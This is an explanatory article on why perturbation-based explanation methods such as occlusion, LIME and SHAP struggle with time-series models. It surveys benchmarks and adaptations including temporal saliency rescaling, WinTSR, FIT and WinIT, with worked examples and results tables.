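# Why model-agnostic explanation methods transfer poorly to time series, and how they have been adapted

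## How model-agnostic explanations work, and what they assume about data

A model-agnostic explanation method explains a machine-learning model's prediction by altering the input and recording how the output changes. Users need only feed inputs to the model and read its outputs. Three of the best-known methods are occlusion (2013), LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, 2016) and SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations, 2017). All three produce attributions, which are scores for how much each part of an input contributed to one prediction. Drawn over the input, the scores form a saliency map, such as a photograph of a dog with its face highlighted.

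A time series is a sequence of measurements taken over time, such as the hourly level of air pollution in a city or the voltage that electrodes record from a beating heart. Models that classify or forecast time series are often as opaque as image classifiers, and researchers have tried to explain them with the same methods they use for image classifiers. *TIMING* (2025), a paper on attributions for time series, notes that the evidence for these methods comes mostly from images and language. Whether they also work for time series depends on what they assume about their input.

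### One recipe, three ways of assigning credit

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, showed that 26 explanation methods, including these three, follow the same basic plan:

1. Divide the input into units that the explanation will score. In a table the units are columns. In a photograph they are usually superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels.
2. Remove some of the units. Most models cannot accept an input with a hole in it, so removal in practice means substitution: a replacement value, such as zero, an average or a value from another example, goes where the unit was. Papers often call this value the baseline or the background, and the deliberate change a perturbation.
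3. Feed the altered input to the model and record the output, usually the probability of the predicted class.
4. Repeat with other units missing, and turn the recorded outputs into one score per unit.

Suppose a classifier receives a photograph of a dog in two patches, face and body, and grey stands for a missing patch. With made-up numbers, the outputs might be:

| Visible patches | Probability of "dog" |
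|---|---|
| Face and body | 0.9 |
| Face only | 0.7 |
| Body only | 0.5 |
| Neither | 0.1 |

Occlusion is the simplest way to turn these outputs into a score. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across photographs and recorded the classifier's output at every position. When the square covered the face of a pomeranian, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply, and with the face hidden but a ball in view, the top label became "tennis ball". A unit's score is the fall in output when that unit alone is hidden. The face in the example scores 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, and the body 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2. These add up to 0.6, although hiding both patches lowers the output by 0.8, because the patch that stays visible supplies some of the same evidence as the hidden one. If either patch alone were enough for 0.9, occlusion would score both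 at zero.

LIME works from many versions of the input, each with a random combination of units missing. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, fit a simple model to the outputs for these versions. The simple model is a surrogate: it imitates the complex model, but only near the one input in question. For an altered version z, let z′ be the list of ones and zeros that records which units are still there. The surrogate g is a constant plus a weight for each unit present, and LIME looks for the weights that minimise

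Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

Here f(z) is the complex model's output, and π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²) gives more weight to versions z that are closer to the original input x, as measured by the distance D. The width σ sets how fast the weight falls with distance. A further term limits how many units the explanation may use.

In the dog example, suppose each grey patch halves a version's weight in the fit, so the untouched photograph has weight 1, a version with one grey patch has ½, and the version with both has ¼. The best-fitting surrogate then gives 0.189, plus 0.467 if the face is visible and 0.267 if the body is visible. These last two numbers are the attributions. For the untouched photograph, the surrogate gives 0.92 and the model gives 0.90. They differ because the surrogate is fitted to all four versions at once and need not match any of them exactly.

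SHAP removes that looseness with a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. Imagine adding units to an empty input one at a time. A unit's Shapley value is its average contribution to the output over all the orders in which the units could be added. In the notation of Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, slightly simplified, the value of unit i is

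φᵢ = Σ [ s! (M − s − 1)! / M! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

M is the number of units, the sum runs over every set S of units without i, s is the size of S, and v(S) is the output when only the units in S are present. The factorial fraction is the share of orderings of the units in which exactly those in S come before i.

Two patches can be added in two orders. Adding the face first raises the output from 0.1 to 0.7, a gain of 0.6, and adding it second raises the output from 0.5 to 0.9, a gain of 0.4. Its Shapley value is the average gain, 0.5. The body gains 0.4 or 0.2, so its value is 0.3. The two values sum to 0.8, the difference between the outputs for the empty and full photographs. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. They proved that, among explanations that add up one score per unit, only Shapley values combine it with two other properties: a missing unit scores zero, and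 a unit's score never falls when the model changes in a way that increases the unit's contribution or leaves it the same.

The same paper connects SHAP to LIME. LIME's regression returns Shapley values if a version that keeps k of the M units gets the influence (M − 1) / [C(M, k) · k · (M − k)], where C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k units out of M. This influence is infinite for the full and the empty input, so the surrogate must match the model at both. For the dog, the constant must be 0.1 and the two weights must add up to 0.8, and the closest fit to the two remaining versions is again 0.5 and 0.3. This regression, called KernelSHAP, is attractive because it is efficient. The number of possible sets doubles with every extra unit and passes a million at twenty units, so any practical method has to estimate the values from a sample of sets.

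The three methods all rank the face above the body but disagree about the amounts. With real models, methods can also disagree about the ranking. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions, and that a score is meaningful only relative to choices such as what counts as a feature being absent.

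### What "model-agnostic" rules out

Ribeiro and colleagues call an explainer model-agnostic if it treats the model as a black box. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) specify in *RISE* that the explainer has access only to the model's inputs and outputs, not to its weights, internal activations or gradients (the rates at which the output changes with each input value). Their method, RISE, meets this standard. It covers an image with random masks and scores each pixel by the model's average output over the masks that leave it visible.

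The strict sense of "model-agnostic" is useful because many explanation methods for time series require more than query access to the model. Some need gradients, and others need training data to fit an auxiliary model. In *Encoding Time-Series Explanations through Self-Supervised Model Behavior Consistency*, Queen, Hartvigsen and colleagues train an explainer that starts from a copy of part of the network under study and learns from that network's internal representations. Someone who can only send queries to a model on another company's server cannot use this method. KernelSHAP requires less, since it doesn't use the model's internals, but it does need a background set of examples from which to take replacement values.

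### What tables and photographs supply

Model-agnostic explanation methods work best when each unit of the input means the same thing in every instance, one unit can be removed without changing the others, some replacement value can represent a unit's absence, and a person can read the resulting explanation map.

A table of patients nearly meets all four assumptions. The column "age" holds an age in every row, and a high score for age is easy to understand. Removing a feature is less straightforward. KernelSHAP replaces the patient's age with ages from other rows and averages the model's outputs. Lundberg and Lee's definition requires values that are plausible given everything else known about the patient, and they state that the simpler procedure assumes independent features. If the table also lists years of employment, the procedure will produce patients who are twenty years old and have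 worked for thirty years. Such inputs are out-of-distribution, meaning unlike anything in the model's training data, and the outputs for them may reveal little about how the model normally behaves.

The choice of replacement for a removed feature is also not obvious. Zero is a poor replacement for a missing age because it is a valid age. By default, LIME's version for tables draws a replacement from a different range of the same column. Covert and colleagues point out that the result still depends on the original value, so the feature is not fully removed.

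Photographs meet the conditions more loosely. The same pixel can show fur in one picture and sky in the next, so LIME divides each picture into its own superpixels, which are meaningful to a person looking at it. Using grey or black to represent absence is a convention, and it can mislead. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that a classifier may mistake an oval piece of a photograph on a plain canvas for a balloon. Blurring can remove too little, since a good classifier can fill in a small blurred region from the pixels around it. Ribeiro and colleagues also note that no selection of superpixels can explain a model that labels sepia-toned pictures "retro". Still, anyone can look at the finished map and see whether the highlighted region shows the relevant object, such as a dog.

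### A heartbeat recording

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity, typically hundreds of times a second. Each recorded moment is a time step. When several electrodes record at once, each signal derived from them is a channel. A normal beat is a tall, narrow spike with lower, rounder waves on either side, and then the line is almost flat until the next beat.

According to *L2GTX* (Mekonnen, Longo and colleagues, 2026), explainers for images and tables are hard to adapt to time series because of strong temporal dependence, events of varying length, and patterns that shift position from one instance to the next.

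Removing readings separately works poorly in a time series because the readings depend on one another over time. If one reading near the top of the spike is removed, its neighbours still show roughly how high it was, and an arbitrary replacement creates a jump that no heart would produce. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Economic Time Series* (2025), a review of methods for economic data, makes the same criticism of the random noise that LIME adds. It also points out that LIME favours nearby versions, but the original method doesn't specify whether "local" in time means adjacent moments or moments with a similar past.

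The other two properties make the units hard to define. A spike lasts a small fraction of a second while a rhythm disturbance may last minutes, so no single window length suits both, and a fixed window can cut an event in half. Since a recording can begin at any point in the cycle, time step 100 may be the peak of a beat in one patient and a flat stretch in another. The raw series therefore has no equivalent of the column "age", which means the same thing for every patient.

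The replacement value is also a problem. Rezaei and Liu (2024) argue in *Explanation Space* that absence is not well defined in time series, and that standard data preparation makes this worse. Researchers often rescale each series to have a mean of zero before they train a model. In a series of a household appliance's power consumption, zero originally means "off", but after rescaling, "off" is a negative number and zero is the average draw. An explainer that removes a time step by setting it to zero therefore in effect switches the appliance on. In an ECG, inactivity is a run of nearly constant values, which can be at any level. When Rezaei and Liu shifted a power series so that its minimum was zero again, false attributions on the stretches without any signal disappeared. They showed this with DeepLIFT, an explainer that uses a network's internals, but occlusion with zeros also assumes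 that zero means absence.

Finally, the maps are hard to read. Queen and colleagues observe that people cannot interpret large time-series datasets by eye as they can images and text, and that the informative readings are often dense, whereas those in an image are sparse. Schlegel, Vo and colleagues (2021), in *TS-MULE*, add that a superpixel mostly corresponds to a recognisable object, whereas dividing a series into meaningful parts requires domain knowledge, and sometimes more than that.

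Some of these problems also arise with images. Adjacent pixels depend on one another, which is why a classifier can still infer what a blurred patch contains, and LIME disrupts that structure every time it greys out a superpixel. A dog can also appear anywhere in a photograph and fill a tenth of it or nearly all of it. But photographs have recognisable units, and people can read the maps that explain them. Software can often find a face-sized patch by following colour and edges, and a viewer who sees the grass highlighted instead of the dog knows at once that either the model or the explanation needs a closer look. Most viewers can't make that check on a highlighted run of forty voltages.

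In *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) compared how well several of the same explainers worked on images, time series and tables. Their images were silhouettes of artificial birds built from parts such as a beak, wings and a tail. To get a time series, they traced each bird's outline and recorded its distance from a central point, which gave up to 1,251 time steps. They could then remove a wing from the drawing, trace it again, and measure how much that wing had mattered to the model. The table lists the average overlap between each explainer's map and the true one, where 1 is a perfect match.

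| Explainer | Silhouettes | Time series |
|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.343 | 0.522 |
| LIME | 0.293 | 0.442 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.342 | 0.007 |

KernelSHAP almost completely failed when it treated every time step as its own unit. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues suggest that it suffered from treating time steps as independent, and perhaps also from a very small background set. Treating time steps as independent cannot fully explain the result, because LIME in its setting for tables also perturbs time steps individually, and it did far better. But a variant of SHAP that scores windows of time steps reached 0.424 with the same kind of background set, so the size of the unit does seem to matter for SHAP.

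The two columns are evidence against the idea that every explainer used for images fails on time series. They do not show that LIME explains time series better than images, because the results come from different models, and the time series model was much less accurate.

### AUPRC and the deletion test

Comparisons like this one need a measure of quality, and two measures recur throughout the literature on time series.

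The first requires a known answer, so researchers build artificial series, insert the informative part themselves, and check whether an explainer ranks those time steps above the rest. Going down the ranking from the top, precision is the share of time steps so far that are informative, and recall is the share of all informative time steps found. AUPRC is the area under the curve of precision against recall. A perfect ranking scores 1. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* explains that a random ranking scores the share of informative time steps in the data rather than 0.5. That share is about 0.09 if there are ten uninformative time steps for each informative one. An AUPRC of 0.3 can therefore be respectable on one dataset and no better than random on another. *xaitimesynth* (2026), a software package for building such series, offers a normalised version that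 corrects for this.

The deletion test doesn't require a known correct explanation, so it also works on real data. Petsiuk and colleagues remove parts of an image in order of attribution, highest first, and plot the model's output. The faster the output falls, the smaller the area under the curve and the better the explanation scores. In the dog example, removing the face first takes the output from 0.9 to 0.5 to 0.1, an area of 0.5. Removing the body first takes it from 0.9 to 0.7 to 0.1, an area of 0.6, so an explanation that ranks the face above the body scores better. *TimeREISE* (2022) applied the test to time series along with its reverse, insertion, which starts from a series of mean values and restores the top-ranked points first.

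The deletion test also needs a replacement value, so it alters inputs in the same way as occlusion. If both replace part of a heartbeat with zeros, an occlusion explanation can pass the test because the model reacts strongly to zeros, regardless of how it handles real heartbeats.

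## The 2020 benchmark with planted signals

Many time series record dozens of quantities at once, so an explanation has to identify which quantity, or channel, mattered as well as when. A doctor who learns that hour 30 of a hospital stay raised a patient's predicted risk will want to know whether the reason was blood pressure or a lab result. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Multivariate Time Series Classification*, Serramazza, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) point out that a photograph's red, green and blue channels all carry necessary information, while a time series often has channels that contribute nothing to the classification or even hinder it.

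In *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020) tested whether explainers can identify which channels matter at which times. They concluded that methods that work on images generally fail on series with several channels.

### Seventy artificial datasets

Every artificial series had 50 channels and 50 time steps, giving 2,500 cells, each of which is one channel at one time step. Ismail and colleagues first generated a background for each channel independently, using one of seven processes. The simplest was random noise. Two others were a sine wave with added noise and an autoregressive process, in which each value is 0.9 times the previous one plus noise. The remaining four were an irregular wave, two other kinds of autoregressive process, and a mixture of Gaussian processes, which are random curves with a chosen smoothness.

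They then picked a block of cells and planted the signal there. They added a constant, usually 1, to every cell in the block for series in the positive class, and subtracted it for series in the negative class. A good explanation should highlight the block and nothing else.

Combining ten layouts of the block with the seven processes gave 70 datasets. In the standard Middle Box layout, the block filled more than 35% of the cells, and in Moving Box its position changed from one series to the next. Small versions of both filled less than 10%. Other layouts imitated anomalies, with a short burst across most channels or a few unusual channels over most of the series. In two layouts, the class depended on the block's position, not on whether its values were high or low.

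The classifiers came from three families. The recurrent networks were LSTMs, which read a series one step at a time and carry a memory forward. Temporal convolutional networks (TCNs) slide filters along the time axis, and transformers compare all time steps with one another. The reported results are for models with accuracy above 95%, so a classifier's failure to detect the signal can't explain a poor map.

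Six of the ten explainers needed gradients or other access to the network's internals: plain gradients, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad, DeepLIFT, Gradient SHAP and Deep SHAP. The other four only needed to query the network. Three of these were perturbation methods: occlusion, ablation (which replaces cells or groups of cells with a fixed value) and permutation (which shuffles a channel's values between series). The fourth, Shapley value sampling, estimates Shapley values from a random sample of the orders in which features can be added. The benchmark did not include LIME or KernelSHAP.

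To score a map, Ismail and colleagues removed the highest-ranked cells until these made up a set share of the total attribution. Since they had generated the data, they could fill the gaps with new draws from the same process instead of zeros. They recorded the fall in accuracy and compared the removed cells with the planted block. Their version of AUPRC weights each cell by its attribution instead of counting cells, so its values can't be compared with those in other papers.

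### Right moments, wrong channels

Most combinations of network and explainer did poorly. Their maps often picked out the right time steps but marked nearly every channel at those steps as important, regardless of its values.

Suppose the block covers 30 of the 50 channels for 30 time steps. A map that shades all 50 channels during those steps includes every informative cell, so its recall is 1. Its precision is 0.6, because 30 of every 50 shaded cells are informative. If the block covers only 5 channels, precision falls to 0.1. Ismail and colleagues found this pattern of very high recall and very low precision when they scored the channels separately from the time steps.

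The choice of network affected the scores more than the choice of explainer. With the standard LSTM, removing the top-ranked cells hurt accuracy about as much as removing cells at random. *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training* (Ismail, Feizi and Corrada Bravo, 2021) later reported averages for this benchmark, expressed as differences from a random ranking. The table gives these averages for two of the gradient-based explainers. A value of zero or below means the explainer did no better than a random ranking.

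| Network | Plain gradients, precision | Plain gradients, recall | Integrated Gradients, precision | Integrated Gradients, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | −0.113 | −0.017 | −0.083 | 0.062 |
| LSTM with attention to earlier inputs | 0.060 | 0.075 | 0.188 | 0.185 |
| TCN | 0.106 | 0.125 | 0.233 | 0.191 |
| Transformer | −0.054 | 0.102 | 0.061 | 0.182 |

The LSTM has a separate problem. *Interpretable Deep Learning for Time Series* (Ismail, 2022) shows that its gradients fade with distance from the end of the series. The gradient for an early time step is a product with one factor for every later step, and the network's gates keep these factors below 1. If each factor is 0.9, a time step 40 places from the end keeps about 1.5% of its gradient. When Ismail planted the signal at the start of a series, the LSTM's map highlighted the last few steps. The derivation covers only gradients,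 so it doesn't show that occlusion must also fail on an LSTM.

### The same data as a picture

Ismail and colleagues tested whether the time axis caused the problem by giving the same data to an ordinary image network, which treated the 50-by-50 grid of values as a picture. This network's saliency maps separated the informative cells from the rest, while the TCN's maps highlighted whole time steps.

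Ismail and colleagues also converted 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits into series of different shapes. The TCN produced a readable map when a digit was one channel with 784 time steps. The maps were harder to read with two channels of 392 steps or 28 channels of 28 steps. They inferred that explanations break down when the input has both a time axis and a channel axis, and that the two become conflated. They did not recommend treating series as images, because this often makes the model less accurate.

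Referees for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS interpreted this evidence differently in their published reviews of *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* (2020). The comparison convinced one referee that the problem is specific to time-series models. Another objected that the conclusion had more to do with how the data were generated than with the explainers.

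The image network and the TCN are also different models and may use the data differently. A TCN mixes all the channels at a time step from its first layer onwards. If it has learned to respond slightly to uninformative channels, a map that highlights those channels describes the model correctly, but the benchmark still counts this as an error. The 2021 paper partly supports this reading. Ismail and colleagues changed only the training, teaching the networks to give the same output when random values replaced inputs with small gradients. For the TCN with Integrated Gradients, the precision advantage over random rose from 0.233 to 0.291. Since the explainer was unchanged, at least part of the original error came from the model.

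### Temporal saliency rescaling

Since most explainers found the right time steps, Ismail and colleagues proposed to score the time steps first and the channels second. Their method, temporal saliency rescaling (TSR), can be added to any explainer:

1. Compute the explainer's usual map for the series.
2. Set all channels to zero at one time step, compute the map again, and add up the absolute changes over the whole map. The total is the time-relevance score of that step. Repeat this for every time step.
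3. At each time step whose score is above a threshold, set one channel at a time to zero and add up the changes in the map in the same way. This gives a relevance score for each channel. At all other time steps the channels score zero.
4. Multiply the two scores to get the final attribution of each cell.

For example, suppose a map scores blood pressure 0.9 and heart rate 0.8 at hour 30, although only blood pressure mattered. Suppose also that removing the whole hour changes the map by 8, removing blood pressure changes it by 3, and removing heart rate changes it by 0.5. The new scores are 8 × 3 = 24 for blood pressure and 8 × 0.5 = 4 for heart rate, which separates the two channels clearly.

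These are the weighted AUPRC values for the TCN:

| Explainer | Middle Box | Moving Box |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 0.294 | 0.241 |
| Plain gradients | 0.331 | 0.225 |
| Deep SHAP | 0.344 | 0.288 |
| Plain gradients with TSR | 0.399 | 0.335 |

TSR improved on plain gradients by 0.068 and 0.110, but on Deep SHAP, which needed no rescaling, by only 0.055 and 0.047. The comparison doesn't include a random ranking, so it is hard to tell how good 0.399 is on a layout where more than a third of the cells can be informative. TSR did not improve SmoothGrad's maps.

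TSR takes a lot of computation because it recomputes the whole map every time it removes part of the input. With T time steps, N channels and a share α of the time steps skipped in step 3, it needs about T + T(1 − α)N maps. For one of these series, that is 2,550 maps if no steps are skipped and 300 if 90% are. Occlusion of single cells takes about 2,500 queries per map, so using it with TSR would take more than six million queries to explain one prediction if no steps are skipped. Ismail and colleagues also describe a faster version that removes each time step once and each channel once, which needs only T + N maps, or 100 here.

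### WinTSR

*WinTSR* (Islam and Fox, 2025) keeps the two scores but removes the underlying explainer. It replaces all channels at a time step with random values and measures how much the model's output changes, whereas TSR measures how much a map changes. It then does the same for each cell and multiplies the two changes. WinTSR is therefore strictly model-agnostic, while TSR is model-agnostic only if its underlying explainer is. Explaining a forecast from 96 hours of data in five channels takes 96 queries for the time steps and 480 for the cells.

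Islam and Fox tested WinTSR on electricity use, road traffic and hospital deaths, with five recent models, including one built on a language model. It was 32 to 367 times faster than TSR. For one transformer, WinTSR took 6.3 minutes and TSR took 1,002.

On these real data, Islam and Fox used a deletion test and also measured how far the output moved when they masked everything except the top-ranked cells. WinTSR had the best average rank on all three datasets, and plain ablation came second. Ablation is the most informative comparison because WinTSR is essentially ablation multiplied by a time score. When they masked the top-ranked cells of the electricity data, WinTSR scored between 11.8 and 13.0 across the five models and ablation scored between 10.6 and 12.0, where higher is better. On the hospital data the two were nearly equal, and ablation was ahead for one model.

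The rescaling therefore seems to help a little, but these datasets are a weak test of whether it fixes the confusion of channels. The electricity and traffic data have only five channels each, and four of them encode the month, day, hour and day of the week.

### A shift in level is an easy signal

The planted signal in most of the 2020 datasets was a change in level, and the order of the values inside the block made no difference. With a block of 900 cells in a background of independent random noise, the signal moves the sum of all 2,500 values up or down by 900, while the noise typically moves it by about 50. A classifier could therefore separate the classes by adding up the values, wherever the block was.

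Serramazza and colleagues confirmed that the task depends little on time. They generated three new datasets with the same method, each with 20 channels, 100 time steps and a fixed block that filled 5% of the cells. A ridge classifier, a simple linear model that treats every cell as a separate column of a table, reached 100% accuracy on all three. Its weights, read as an explanation, had an AUPRC of 1.0. They recommended against using these benchmarks for time series, at least with such settings. They tested only blocks that stay in one place, so their result doesn't rule out the harder layouts, especially those where only the position of the block matters.

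They also ran SHAP on the new data, using segments of ten time steps as the units and a classifier called ROCKET. When they joined the channels end to end into one series, SHAP's AUPRC was 0.99 on the irregular waves but 0.16 on random noise and 0.29 on the autoregressive series, compared with 0.05 for random scores. ROCKET classified the waves perfectly but was only 72% to 73% accurate on the other two. The segments lined up exactly with the planted block, which helped SHAP. Even so, a model-agnostic method can find the right channels at the right time when the model has learned the task and the units fit the signal.

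Real classes often differ in ways that these data don't contain. *ShapeX* (2025) makes this criticism of later artificial datasets that plant segments with unusually high values, because they resemble anomaly detection, whereas real classes are often defined by a temporal pattern. The NeurIPS meta-review accepted that the results might not carry over to real data but called the datasets useful as a kind of "unit test". That seems fair, since an explainer should be able to find a raised block, but doing so doesn't show that it can find the shape of a heartbeat.

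Ismail and colleagues left the mathematical reason for the failure as an open question. *XTSC-Bench* (2023) used their data generator for 120 datasets. *TempShap* (2026) cites the 2020 study for the claim that saliency conflates time and channels, but *TempShap* is about forecasting and the study covered only classification. The citation also appears in a passage on general methods that include LIME, which the study didn't test.

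### An earlier and more optimistic result

A year before the benchmark, Schlegel, Arnout and colleagues (2019) concluded in *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of XAI Methods on Time Series* that explainers from images and text do work on time series. They tested five explainers, including LIME and SHAP, on ten real datasets, including heartbeats, earthquakes and electrical devices. They altered the time steps with the highest attributions and compared the loss of accuracy with the loss from altering the same number of random time steps.

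The table shows the average loss for two of the four alterations. "Mean" flattens a short stretch to its average. "Inverted" subtracts each value from the maximum, so a peak becomes a trough.

| Network | Alteration | SHAP | LIME | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | Mean | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Convolutional | Inverted | 0.46 | 0.32 | 0.45 |
| Recurrent | Mean | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
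| Recurrent | Inverted | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| ResNet-based | Mean | 0.38 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| ResNet-based | Inverted | 0.40 | 0.06 | 0.21 |

SHAP beat random selection with every network. LIME was the weakest explainer overall and did worse than random on the ResNet-based models, which are deeper convolutional networks. Schlegel and colleagues suspected that LIME's linear surrogate had too many separate time steps to fit. In the silhouette experiment by Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, however, LIME came out far ahead of KernelSHAP, so neither study settles which of the two suits time series better.

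The two conclusions conflict less than they appear to. All ten of these datasets had a single channel, so a map could not highlight the wrong one, and the 2020 study also found readable maps for single-channel series. Schlegel and colleagues tested whether the highlighted moments matter to the model, and Ismail and colleagues found that the methods identify such moments in most cases. Schlegel and colleagues also found the heatmaps hard for people to interpret and called for more abstract ways to present explanations.

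The inverted rows also show how strongly replacement values can affect such a test. Inverting random time steps lowered the convolutional network's accuracy by 0.45, almost as much as inverting the steps SHAP ranked highest.

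## Removing one measurement from a dependent series: FIT and WinIT

Whether a replacement value is realistic depends on the values around it. A simple artificial series shows how much. In a first-order autoregressive series, each value is a fixed fraction of the previous one plus random noise:

xₜ = 0.9 · xₜ₋₁ + noise

If the noise has mean 0 and variance 1, the values of a long series have mean 0, variance 1 / (1 − 0.9²) = 5.26, and a standard deviation of about 2.3. Zero is therefore the most typical value.

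Knowing the values just before and after a missing one gives a much more precise estimate of it. Given these two neighbours, the missing value has an expected value of 0.9 / (1 + 0.9²), or about 0.497, times their sum, and its variance is 1 / (1 + 0.9²), or about 0.55. If both neighbours equal 4, the expected value is 3.98 and the standard deviation is 0.74, so a zero is more than five standard deviations away. An explainer that sets this one step to zero therefore creates a series that the process would almost never produce.

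### Unrealistic or uninformative

The obvious remedy, drawing the replacement from values that are plausible given the neighbours, can understate a measurement's importance. Suppose a model outputs the value at one time step and uses no other input. That value is 4.2, and the values on either side are both 4. Replacing it with zero changes the output by 4.2. Realistic replacements average 3.98, so they lower the output by only 0.22 on average, and the step looks unimportant.

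Zero gives the better answer here because the model is simple. A neural network trained on smooth series may react to the sudden drop itself, because the altered series is out-of-distribution. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) makes the general point that real data satisfy constraints linking the inputs, and that combining inputs from different examples usually breaks those constraints.

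Correlated columns in a table cause the same problem. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) discusses a model that receives both weight and body mass index. Realistic replacements tend to spread the credit between such columns, while replacements that ignore the correlation show which of the two the model uses. In a time series, nearly every value is strongly correlated with the values on either side. In the autoregressive example, the two neighbours account for about 90% of a value's variance.

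Using a different constant doesn't solve the problem. *Explaining Time Series via Contrastive and Locally Sparse Perturbations* (2024), a paper on learned masks, measured how closely altered series resembled the original data (higher scores are closer). On one artificial dataset, mean replacements scored −30.8, zeros −25.2 and learned replacements −23.3. Constants and noise can also fail to remove all the information, a limitation *timeXplain* (2020) acknowledges in its own replacements.

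Removing a longer stretch helps because the remaining neighbours are further away. If nine consecutive steps are missing from the autoregressive series, the middle one has a variance of 2.54 given the values at both ends. With nineteen missing steps, the variance is 4.12, close to the full variance of 5.26. However, the explanation then no longer shows which of the nineteen steps mattered.

### Feature occlusion and FIT

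*What went wrong and when?* (Tonekaboni, Campbell and colleagues, 2020) compares a new method with two versions of occlusion. The first, feature occlusion, draws replacement values from a uniform distribution. The second, augmented feature occlusion, draws them from the values that the same channel takes elsewhere in the data. A heart rate is then replaced by a real heart rate, but the draw ignores the patient's heart rate an hour earlier. In the autoregressive series, where the removed value has a 4 on either side, only about 13% of such draws would land within two standard deviations of the expected 3.98.

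Their own method, FIT (Feature Importance in Time), is for models that make a new prediction at every time step, such as an hourly estimate of a patient's risk of dying. It starts from the change in the prediction since the previous step and calculates how much of that change each new measurement explains:

score of channel S = KL(P_now ‖ P_before) − KL(P_now ‖ P_S)

P_now is the model's current prediction, and P_before is its prediction one step earlier. P_S is what the model would predict now if S were the only channel with a new measurement. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the second distribution is from the first and is zero if they are the same.

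Suppose a patient's risk rises from 0.2 to 0.7 at hour 30, which makes the first term 0.58. If the new blood pressure alone would have raised the risk to 0.6, the second term is 0.02 and blood pressure scores 0.56. If the new heart rate alone would have raised the risk only to 0.25, heart rate scores 0.14. A measurement that on its own would have lowered the risk gets a negative score.

FIT obtains P_S in three steps:

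1. Train a generator on the series that the model learned from. The generator is a recurrent network that reads the history up to the previous step and outputs a joint distribution for all channels at the current step, including their correlations.
2. Keep the measurement of channel S and draw the other channels from this distribution, given the history and the measurement of S.
3. Feed each completed series to the model and average the predictions.

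FIT reverses occlusion by removing every new measurement except the one it is scoring. It conditions only on the past and on that measurement. Leaving out future values suits a model that doesn't use them either, but it restores less information. In the autoregressive series, the value after a 4 has a mean of 3.6 and a variance of 1 when only the past is known, compared with a variance of 0.55 when both neighbours are known.

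The definition also prevents FIT from identifying what keeps a prediction constant, because it scores only changes. If low blood pressure keeps the predicted risk at 0.7 for the next ten hours, the first term is zero and no channel can get a positive score during those hours.

### How FIT performed

Tonekaboni and colleagues built three artificial datasets with three channels each. In Spike, the label switches from 0 to 1 at the first spike in one channel, and spikes in the other channels don't affect it. In State, a hidden state determines which of two channels controls the label. Switch-Feature is a harder version of State with three states and smoother series. The table lists the AUPRC.

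| Explainer | Spike | State | Switch-Feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIT | 0.866 | 0.171 | 0.159 |
| Augmented feature occlusion | 0.932 | 0.025 | 0.048 |
| Feature occlusion | 0.894 | 0.023 | 0.031 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.671 | 0.041 | 0.045 |
| LIME | 0.010 | 0.027 | 0.034 |

Both kinds of occlusion beat FIT on the easy task, but FIT was far ahead on the other two. Part of this lead comes from how Tonekaboni and colleagues defined the correct answer. In State, they counted a measurement as informative only at the moment the hidden state changed. Gradient-based methods often found the right channel but highlighted it for as long as the state lasted. Since the label depends on that channel at each of those steps, this highlighting may describe the model correctly and still score badly.

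They also used MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care records from about 40,000 patients at a Boston hospital. One model used vital signs and laboratory results to predict death within 48 hours. Its AUC was 0.79, meaning it ranked a patient who died above one who survived 79% of the time. For patients whose predicted risk had changed sharply, they removed the 50 measurements that each method ranked highest. The AUC fell by 0.133 with FIT's ranking, 0.095 with feature occlusion, 0.087 with LIME and 0.068 with augmented occlusion. For a second model, which predicted treatments such as ventilation, the AUC fell by 0.050 with FIT, less than with LIME (0.064) or Gradient SHAP (0.072). Selecting patients with sharp changes suits a method that explains changes, so the first result probably shows FIT at its best.

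### WinIT and delayed effects

FIT compares predictions only at the step where a measurement arrives, so it misses delayed effects, such as a drug given at hour 10 changing the predicted risk at hour 12. *Temporal Dependencies in Feature Importance for Time Series Prediction* (Leung, Rooke and colleagues, 2023) introduces WinIT (Windowed Feature Importance in Time) to capture these effects.

WinIT also deals with the neighbours that give away a removed value. To find out how much a measurement at time a affects the prediction at a later time b, it replaces the channel's values over the whole stretch from a to b. It then repeats this for the stretch from a + 1 to b and subtracts:

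I(a, b) = [change when a to b is missing] − [change when a + 1 to b is missing]

The change is the absolute difference between the model's predictions with and without the stretch. When b equals a, there is nothing to subtract.

Suppose a spike at hour 10 triggers an alarm at hour 12, removing hours 10 to 12 changes the alarm probability by 0.6, and removing only hours 11 to 12 changes it by 0.1. Hour 10 scores the difference, 0.5. Removing hours 9 to 12 also changes the probability by 0.6, because the spike is again missing, so hour 9 scores zero. A measurement's final attribution is its average effect on the current prediction and the next few. If the window covers three predictions and hour 10 has no effect on the predictions at hours 10 and 11, its final attribution is 0.5 / 3, or about 0.17.

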